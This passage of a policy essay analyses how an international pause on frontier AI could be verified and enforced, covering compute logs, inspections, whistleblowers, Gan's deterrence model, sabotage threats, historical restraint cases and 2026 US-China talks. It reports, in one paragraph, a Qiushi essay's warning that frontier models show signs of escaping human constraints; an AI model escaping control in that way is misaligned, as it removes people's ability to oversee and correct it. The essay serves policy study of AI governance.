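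An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The usual proposal is for each developer to log everything its chips do. For each entry, the developer hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the underlying data without revealing it. Inspectors then choose entries at random and re-run the work in a data centre that both countries built and secured together, so that neither can copy the other's data. If the results don't match, the log is false. Inspectors also add up the chip-hours they have verified, to check that the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run.

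Inspectors need to re-run only a small share of the entries. If they check 1% and a forbidden run accounts for 500 false entries, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it, which nobody can yet guarantee against a determined state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also classify work by measuring power use and network traffic from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a well-resourced government, at least without some access to the code.

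Both countries also have to trust the equipment that produces the logs. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that in decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, because each was too worried that the other's spies would tamper with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding separate devices outside the AI chips to intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Data centres could install some versions without replacing their chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related method for a data centre's network traffic.

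Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that engineers might design, build and install such external devices in as little as several months of focused effort. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious work. Work started now would finish around the end of 2031, after Plan A's agreement takes effect but well before its pause.

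AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading laboratories, where they could read, but not change, the code, internal messages and records of computing jobs through monitoring systems the companies already run. The inspectors would very probably catch a large forbidden training run in a known laboratory, but a rival state would also gain nearly all of the laboratory's secrets. The article responds that states can easily steal these secrets anyway. That may be true, but a government trying to prevent the theft is unlikely to hand them over.

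### People and ideas

A new idea is much harder to detect than a data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites Peter Barnett of MIRI, who analysed the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

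But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using, and using more chips makes the researchers easier to notice. Inspectors could also review the training code on monitored chips for undeclared methods, so a country would struggle to use a secret discovery in its largest data centres.

The best evidence of a secret project may come from the people who work on it. Scher estimates that an agreement would need to watch perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence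 agencies can intercept communications, follow payments for chips and recruit informants without the other country's permission.

Baker and colleagues consider these methods the quickest to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do so that year. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. Real insiders don't act independently, because a sufficiently frightening government can silence nearly all of them at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet Western governments knew little about its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

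AI is also reducing the number of people who would need to know about a secret project. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any human experts. Whistleblowers and interviews are therefore most useful in the next few years, while the technical checks are still being developed. If AI takes over the research before those checks are ready, there may be a period when neither human sources nor technical checks work well.

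### The shrinking window

The limit of about 19 months in Gan's model of a pause depends on how quickly a cheater could catch up. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the follower secretly carries on, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader already knows:

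monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but as the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed, a, the follower would close an initial gap of G in ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months, or about 16 with Gan's starting values. Because its research speeds up, the follower closes the gap in 12 months, still twice its original lag.

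The later in the pause a secret project starts, the faster it catches up, mainly because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the same project would go twice as fast after a year. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. A secret project would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

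Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 units of value if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, while the one left waiting gets 0.6. If the other does find out in time, it restarts development and both get 1.0. Monitoring turns up a breach at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that cheating goes unnoticed for a window of w months is e⁻ᵐʷ. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

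2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0 × (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ),

which means that m × w has to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032.

Each country gains 1.5 from joint restraint compared with a race, so it won't accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan assumes each unit of monitoring, m, lowers the payoff by 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 units. At that level, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than joint restraint raises it, so both would rather race.

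| Change to Gan's main example | Catch-up time needed | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |
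| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and countries willing to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe in a three-year pause by about a third. With monitoring at half price, a cheater who starts after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart at month 36, so the agreement doesn't fail at that point. In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so the window is too short from the beginning.

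These results are discouraging for a five-year pause like Plan A's. In the main example, the agreement stops working before the end of the second year. If the same equations are applied to a five-year pause, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement working only until about month 37. For it to last the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. Near the end, a secret project would need only about five weeks to catch up, so a government that took two months to restart would be too late however good its inspectors were.

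Plan A's pause would begin at a higher level of AI ability than Gan's, so the dates don't carry over exactly. An agreement could also limit chip production, because growing computing power shortens the time available to detect and answer a breach. Both countries would have to give up more, but without the limit a long pause would become harder to enforce with each month. Governments could instead agree on a short pause and renew it only if inspections had become faster or cheaper.

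### What Gan had to assume

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the value that countries place on each outcome, the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the rate of diffusion to fit them. In the main example, governments restart instantly, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If the follower's time also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

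Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating would also leave each country poorly protected if the other cheated anyway. At the start of the pause, Gan's minimum monitoring has only a 32% chance of detecting a breach in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a breach would still succeed 68% of the time. A cautious government might want to cut that to 10%, which would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

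Gan may also overstate how much a follower gains by cheating. In the model, the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. But in the same simulation, a leader that restarted after the full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. So a breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to cripple the leader's computer networks.

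Gan's payoffs also make the game a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, countries would need monitoring only to reassure each other, not to deter cheating, so Gan's limit would not apply in the same form.

### Restarting, sanctions and sabotage

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors find a violation and don't address how governments would respond. Governments have sometimes taken years to do so. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. By Gan's figures, even a one-month delay in restarting would make an AI agreement end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. The parties could respond faster by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a restart.

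Restarting development is the simplest response to a breach, because a country can do it alone. But the threat to restart has to be credible, and the governments most afraid of AI may be the least able to make it so. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

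Sanctions don't require anyone to build dangerous AI, but they work slowly. A country that loses its supply of new chips still has the old ones, and a secret project needs less than a year. Gan's simulations suggest that sanctions might add little time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the start, roughly what chip controls might do, extends its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion from the leader extends it to 14.9, so better security at the leader's laboratories may delay the follower more than chip controls would. Foreign inspectors who read a laboratory's code would detect a breach sooner, but what they learned could also help their own country catch up faster.

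Sabotage could be much quicker. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states would restrain each other by threatening it. They reason, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they would threaten to disrupt the project, for example with cyberattacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to the Longterm Wiki, the possible measures range from espionage to physical attacks on data centres.

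MAIM needs no treaty, but it is probably unstable. A nuclear power can wait for an enemy to attack and then retaliate, as long as enough of its weapons survive. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, without knowing how close the rival is. Waiting too long could be fatal, so a nervous government has a reason to strike early, and its rival has a reason to hide its work. The Longterm Wiki lists similar objections from researchers at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, including unclear red lines and the danger of escalation. AI Frontiers treats sabotage as a fallback if inspections fail, but warns that retaliation could grow into a broader conflict.

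False alarms make sabotage especially risky. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country cheats in a given year, and that inspectors detect 80% of breaches but also report one by mistake in 5% of the years when there isn't one. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is then 1.6% and the chance of a false one is 4.9%, so about three-quarters of alarms are false. Bombing a data centre because of a false alarm may start a war, whereas a government that responds by restarting AI development can stop again, though its rival may have restarted too.

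Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM needs the right stabilising measures. They may be right that powerful states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But the most useful stabilising measures would presumably be clear red lines and reliable information about other states' projects, which governments would also need for a treaty. A state also can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so the threat is weakest against the small hidden sites that inspectors are most likely to miss.

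## What past restraint of technology shows

People have held back from valuable technologies before, sometimes for decades, but they have also signed limits that later collapsed. Optimists and sceptics about AI restraint cite many of the same episodes, so it matters why people held back each time and how researchers chose the cases.

### How researchers collected the cases

Maas, who has drawn on the history of nuclear weapons to study military AI, has compiled about 160 candidate cases of "paths untaken", in which people delayed a technology, never built it, or abandoned it. Sometimes one party decided alone, sometimes several decided together, and sometimes outsiders imposed the limit. Maas rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI, but calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more analysis. Maas concludes only that the record should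 make people slightly more optimistic about restraint.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. She also notes that Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that the mould that makes penicillin killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than is commonly thought. The penicillin case supports only the point about economic forces, since nobody had decided against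 the drug.

Her colleagues at AI Impacts set a stricter test. Their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mostly on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, then study the promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names only three that they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

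Geoengineering is the most striking of these. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the necessary experiments. Their taboo was fragile, however. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

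Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone could have captured the value. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company can charge for most of the benefit. The money people gave up by holding back may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly.

### Nuclear weapons: the forecasts and the count

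On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same press conference he went as high as 25 (Gard 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). More than sixty years later, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) counts nine. People who think AI restraint is possible often cite this gap.

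The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his warning included the words "unless we are successful", as RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021) quotes it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. American intelligence agencies were also much less alarmed than Kennedy, and concluded in June 1963 that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, according to Burr's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012). They were right about the overall spread, though in 1964 they wrongly thought Israel had probably not yet decided to build a bomb.

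Kennedy's figures came from a secret memo by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which Lavoy (2004) describes in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*. McNamara thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built the bomb, but only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them.

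McNamara also estimated how much various countries wanted nuclear weapons. Leaving out France, which had already tested one, and three Soviet satellites that the Soviet Union would not allow to build them, he rated China, Israel, West Germany and Egypt as having at least a moderate motive. Two of them built the bomb. Of the other eleven countries, only India did. Canada could have tested a weapon within two years but had very little wish to. Much of the predicted proliferation did not happen because governments didn't want the weapons enough, which makes it a poor precedent for frontier AI.

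But demand for nuclear weapons was partly a result of policy. In a 1985 review, American intelligence officials found that the incentives to build a bomb had been weaker than they once thought, and that the costs had risen and the expected gains had fallen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, committed most countries to accept inspections, and suppliers restricted exports of nuclear equipment. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for their own weapons, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Weak demand, agreement and pressure all contributed to restraint, but nobody can say exactly how much each mattered.

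The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century, with some failures. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a dispute over Iran. A survey in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) found that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. The treaty can survive a failed conference, but it would be in much more trouble if a rich American ally such as South Korea left.

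The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that were ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building after 1968, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Non-proliferation is therefore a better precedent for stopping AI from spreading to new developers than for getting the United States and China to stop at the frontier.

### A treaty with a substitute

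In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to roughly halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned almost all production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones.

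A treaty restrained CFC production, and cheap substitutes made the limits tolerable. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research into alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it once they looked likely again. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty arguably succeeded because giving up CFCs cost little, but nobody knew in 1980 how cheap the substitutes would be, and companies looked hard for them only when they expected a limit.

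The treaty also gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol might have failed at the start. Several European governments wanted weaker limits, and in 1987 the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The worst known breach began around 2012. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since then, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The breach had gone on for about six years before anyone announced it. That delay did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, a cheater could catch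 up with the leader in a year or less.

### Scientists who stopped and started again

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. They worried that an altered germ might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

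The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax the rules a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

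Asilomar is the closest precedent for a short AI pause, because the people doing the work called for it, named the experiments that had to stop, and planned how to restart. They held back out of concern about the danger, without a treaty or inspectors. They also gave up very little. The field was small, most of it depended on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product.

The rules came under more strain once there was money to be made. By 1977 several groups, including the new company Genentech, were racing to copy the gene for insulin. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had approved it. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The breach did no known harm, but it came only three years after the voluntary pause.

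### Cloned people and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many governments soon banned the cloning of people. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. The restraint came mainly from moral objections, which governments wrote into national laws, and from weak demand. Cloning animals also produces many failed pregnancies and sick newborns, so a doctor who tried it on people would risk terrible results. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it was not binding.

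Editing embryos so that their descendants inherit the change is easier than cloning and might prevent serious diseases. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. This restraint had failed by November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none stopped him or alerted the public in time.

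Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A Russian biologist said in 2019 that he would do something similar, but there are no reports that he did. Grace counts human genetic engineering as a technology that countries barely pursue, even though it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to abstain. So a norm can survive a public breach if people punish the offender. But commercial interest has since grown, and in 2025 an American start-up raised money to research embryo editing.

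Demand for edited babies is still limited because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos. The consequences of the breach also fell mainly on three children, the third born in 2019. Punishing the offender afterwards is a reasonable way to defend a norm when one violation does limited harm, but it would be useless against someone who released an AI nobody could control.

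### The battleship limits

Under the Washington treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped ships and largely stopped building battleships for ten years. Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each keep. The London treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday to the end of 1936 and also limited smaller warships.

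The countries agreed because they could see one another's shipyards and because the race was very expensive. In 1921 the navy took nearly a third of Japan's national budget. The treaties saved a lot of money, but they moved some of the competition to other types of ship. Navies built many cruisers just under the limit of 10,000 tons, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Two of the Japanese conversions, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Anthropic has warned that a cap on pretraining loss could shift competition in a similar way.

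Some countries cheated on the weight of their ships, but the naval treaties ended because Japan left openly. Japanese nationalists found the ratio set for Japan's fleet humiliating. In November 1930, after Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi had pushed through the London treaty, one of them shot him. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the following year Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which weighed nearly twice the old maximum.

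The interwar naval treaties' limits on battleships lasted almost fifteen years from signing, longer than the eleven years that Plan A's agreement would have to survive. The treaties worked fairly well as a delay, though they failed as a permanent settlement. People usually remember them as a failure because they didn't prevent the war in the Pacific.

### What a list of cases can prove

People have held back from useful technologies in several clear cases, and one is enough to refute the claim that they never do. Estimating the chance of AI restraint is much harder, because a forecaster needs to know how often people tried to restrain technologies like AI and failed.

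None of the surveys provides the total number of serious attempts at restraint. If all 160 of Maas's candidates succeeded, the success rate would be 16% for 1,000 attempts and 1.6% for 10,000. AI Impacts likewise set out to find technologies that people resisted, so its three cases can show how resistance works but not how common it is.

Ordinary memory has the opposite bias, favoring failures of restraint over successes. Most people have heard of the atomic bomb, but few have heard that Edward Teller proposed a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because nobody built it. Suppose half of all attempts at restraint succeed, and people remember 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They would then remember four failures for every success and put the success rate at 20%. Searching the archives for unbuilt weapons counters this bias but may overcorrect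 for it.

It can also be unclear whether a case involved restraint at all. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900 and then nearly disappeared. The weak batteries of the time are a simpler explanation for this than the more masculine image of petrol cars, which some people cite. Conversely, when a government gives up a dangerous project, observers may assume that the project could never have worked, even if officials were worried about the danger.

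The choice of which past technologies to compare with AI may matter most. Grace rightly says that the world pursues almost none of the technologies it could, but most of those are worthless, so this is weak evidence about AI. Countries have often refused valuable technologies, but the restraint was usually local. Italy banned nuclear power, for example, while France built dozens of reactors. Rival powers have agreed to limit something that each thought could decide a war in only a handful of cases, such as the battleship limits and the missile treaties of the Cold War. Several of these agreements lasted more than a decade. They are the most relevant comparison for an agreement between the United States and China, but there are too few to reliably estimate how often such restraint succeeds, and they mostly limited weapons that governments already had. A halt before anyone builds superintelligence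 would be more like the restraint on human cloning, but few people wanted to clone humans.

### How AI compares

| Case | Quick private profit from going ahead | Acceptable substitute | Few parties needed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | For some, an ally's protection | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, once companies looked | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Not yet | Other experiments | Yes |
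| Edited babies | Little | Embryo screening | No |
| Battleships | Only for shipbuilders | Cruisers and carriers | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Existing and narrower AI | Yes, for now |

CFCs are the only other entry with large, immediate private profits, and their producers could sell a replacement to the same customers. During a pause, AI companies could keep earning money from existing models, which are a partial substitute for better ones. But existing models can't do what investors hope future models will do, such as replace most human workers.

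AI also pays off quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, whereas the benefits of nuclear power take much longer to arrive. The commenter therefore expects it to be harder to persuade policymakers to support strict rules on AI. This speed also leaves less time for the process that worked for CFCs, where the treaty came thirteen years after the first scientific warning.

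The dangerous part of AI is harder to isolate because the technology has so many uses. Biologists in 1974 could name the experiments they wanted to stop, but AI developers use much the same training methods for a medical assistant and for a system that might help build its own successor.

Korzekwa's most serious worry is that the world might tolerate much less failure in restraining AI than in restraining earlier technologies. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so halving the number is useful even if some countries refuse to join in. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, norms and rules as strong as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate. Having nine nuclear-armed states instead of 25 is a great success for non-proliferation, but having nine uncontrolled superintelligences instead of 25 would be no improvement.

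### Two readings of the same record

A sceptic can explain every success above without assuming that rivals will give up something they badly want. Most countries didn't much want the bomb, CFCs had substitutes, the DNA pause was brief and required little sacrifice, and few parents needed edited embryos. When the great powers wanted a weapon, they built it in enormous numbers, as with nuclear missiles, or in secret, as with the Soviet germ programme. The battleship limits are a partial exception, but Japan dropped them when its leaders no longer thought they served the country. In a reply to Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argues that governments would have to be much more convinced of the danger to restrain their own companies while facing foreign competition. He compares an American pause without an agreement to NATO destroying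 all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

An optimist can answer that the sceptic treats demand and substitutes as fixed, when people had worked to change them. American guarantees made the bomb less attractive to allies, and the threat of regulation led companies to look for alternatives to CFCs. Judging either effort by the incentives at its outset would have been too pessimistic. Sharpe argues that past restraint proves that "inevitable" is a choice and not a law of physics, though he grants that the analogies are imperfect. Grace adds that nobody has an economic reason to build an AI that would probably ruin its maker. An optimist can also point out that AI Impacts chose cases where the harm fell mostly on others, while an AI catastrophe would kill the developers too.

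The sceptic better explains why restraint succeeded where it did, and the optimist is right that those conditions can change. But guarantees and substitutes took years to arrange, and Grace's argument about ruinous AI works only if the people in charge believe AI would be ruinous before they build it. The record is therefore more encouraging for a temporary limit among a few developers than for a permanent ban. Asilomar and the battleship treaties both began with a few parties who could say exactly what they were giving up and for how long. Even so, the biologists had no rival power to fear, and the naval powers signed only once the race had become too expensive for them to want to continue.

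## How likely governments are to try

The naval powers limited their battleships because each wanted the race to end. Neither the United States nor China has shown that it wants the AI race to end. By early December 2026 their leaders had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of accidents, but neither country had accepted a limit on how fast its developers may advance.

### The Trump administration's words and acts

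President Trump opposes restricting AI. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that it was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, quotes him as adding that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he opposes only globalist rules, he might still sign an American law, which he would not do if he opposes all robust regulation. Under either version, he would reject a treaty that limits AI development.

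His administration has nevertheless restrained an AI company. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. The episode shows that the government can stop a leading developer's release at short notice. It is weaker evidence that Washington wants to slow development, because the order lasted less than three weeks and concerned who could use finished models.

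### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. After the Washington summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the dialogue's subject super intelligence, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announces an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups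 could help keep disputes from escalating.

In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be close to the second level of Amodei's ladder, but sharing a test doesn't oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

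After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict AI development. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the agreement has nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories need to keep their lead.

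That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. These limits have legal force, unlike the summit's promises, but they are meant to slow only China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them to strain relations.

The Cold War suggests what a hotline might lead to. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They didn't limit their missiles until 1972. If AI agreements followed the same timetable, a narrow one could come quickly, but limits on frontier development would arrive around 2035, six years after the deal in Plan A.

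### What Chinese officials have said

China's public position is friendlier to an agreement. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the new dialogue with the US an "important pathway". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' messages in Shenzhen. But Xi also told that meeting that AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to adopt AI more widely. China's planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng.

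The most striking Chinese statement is a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

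The essay is evidence against the claim that Chinese officials never take loss of control seriously. That matters because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to hold back, even when its rival does. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. It would be much better evidence if China accepted foreign inspectors, because it would have to give up some secrecy.

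### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

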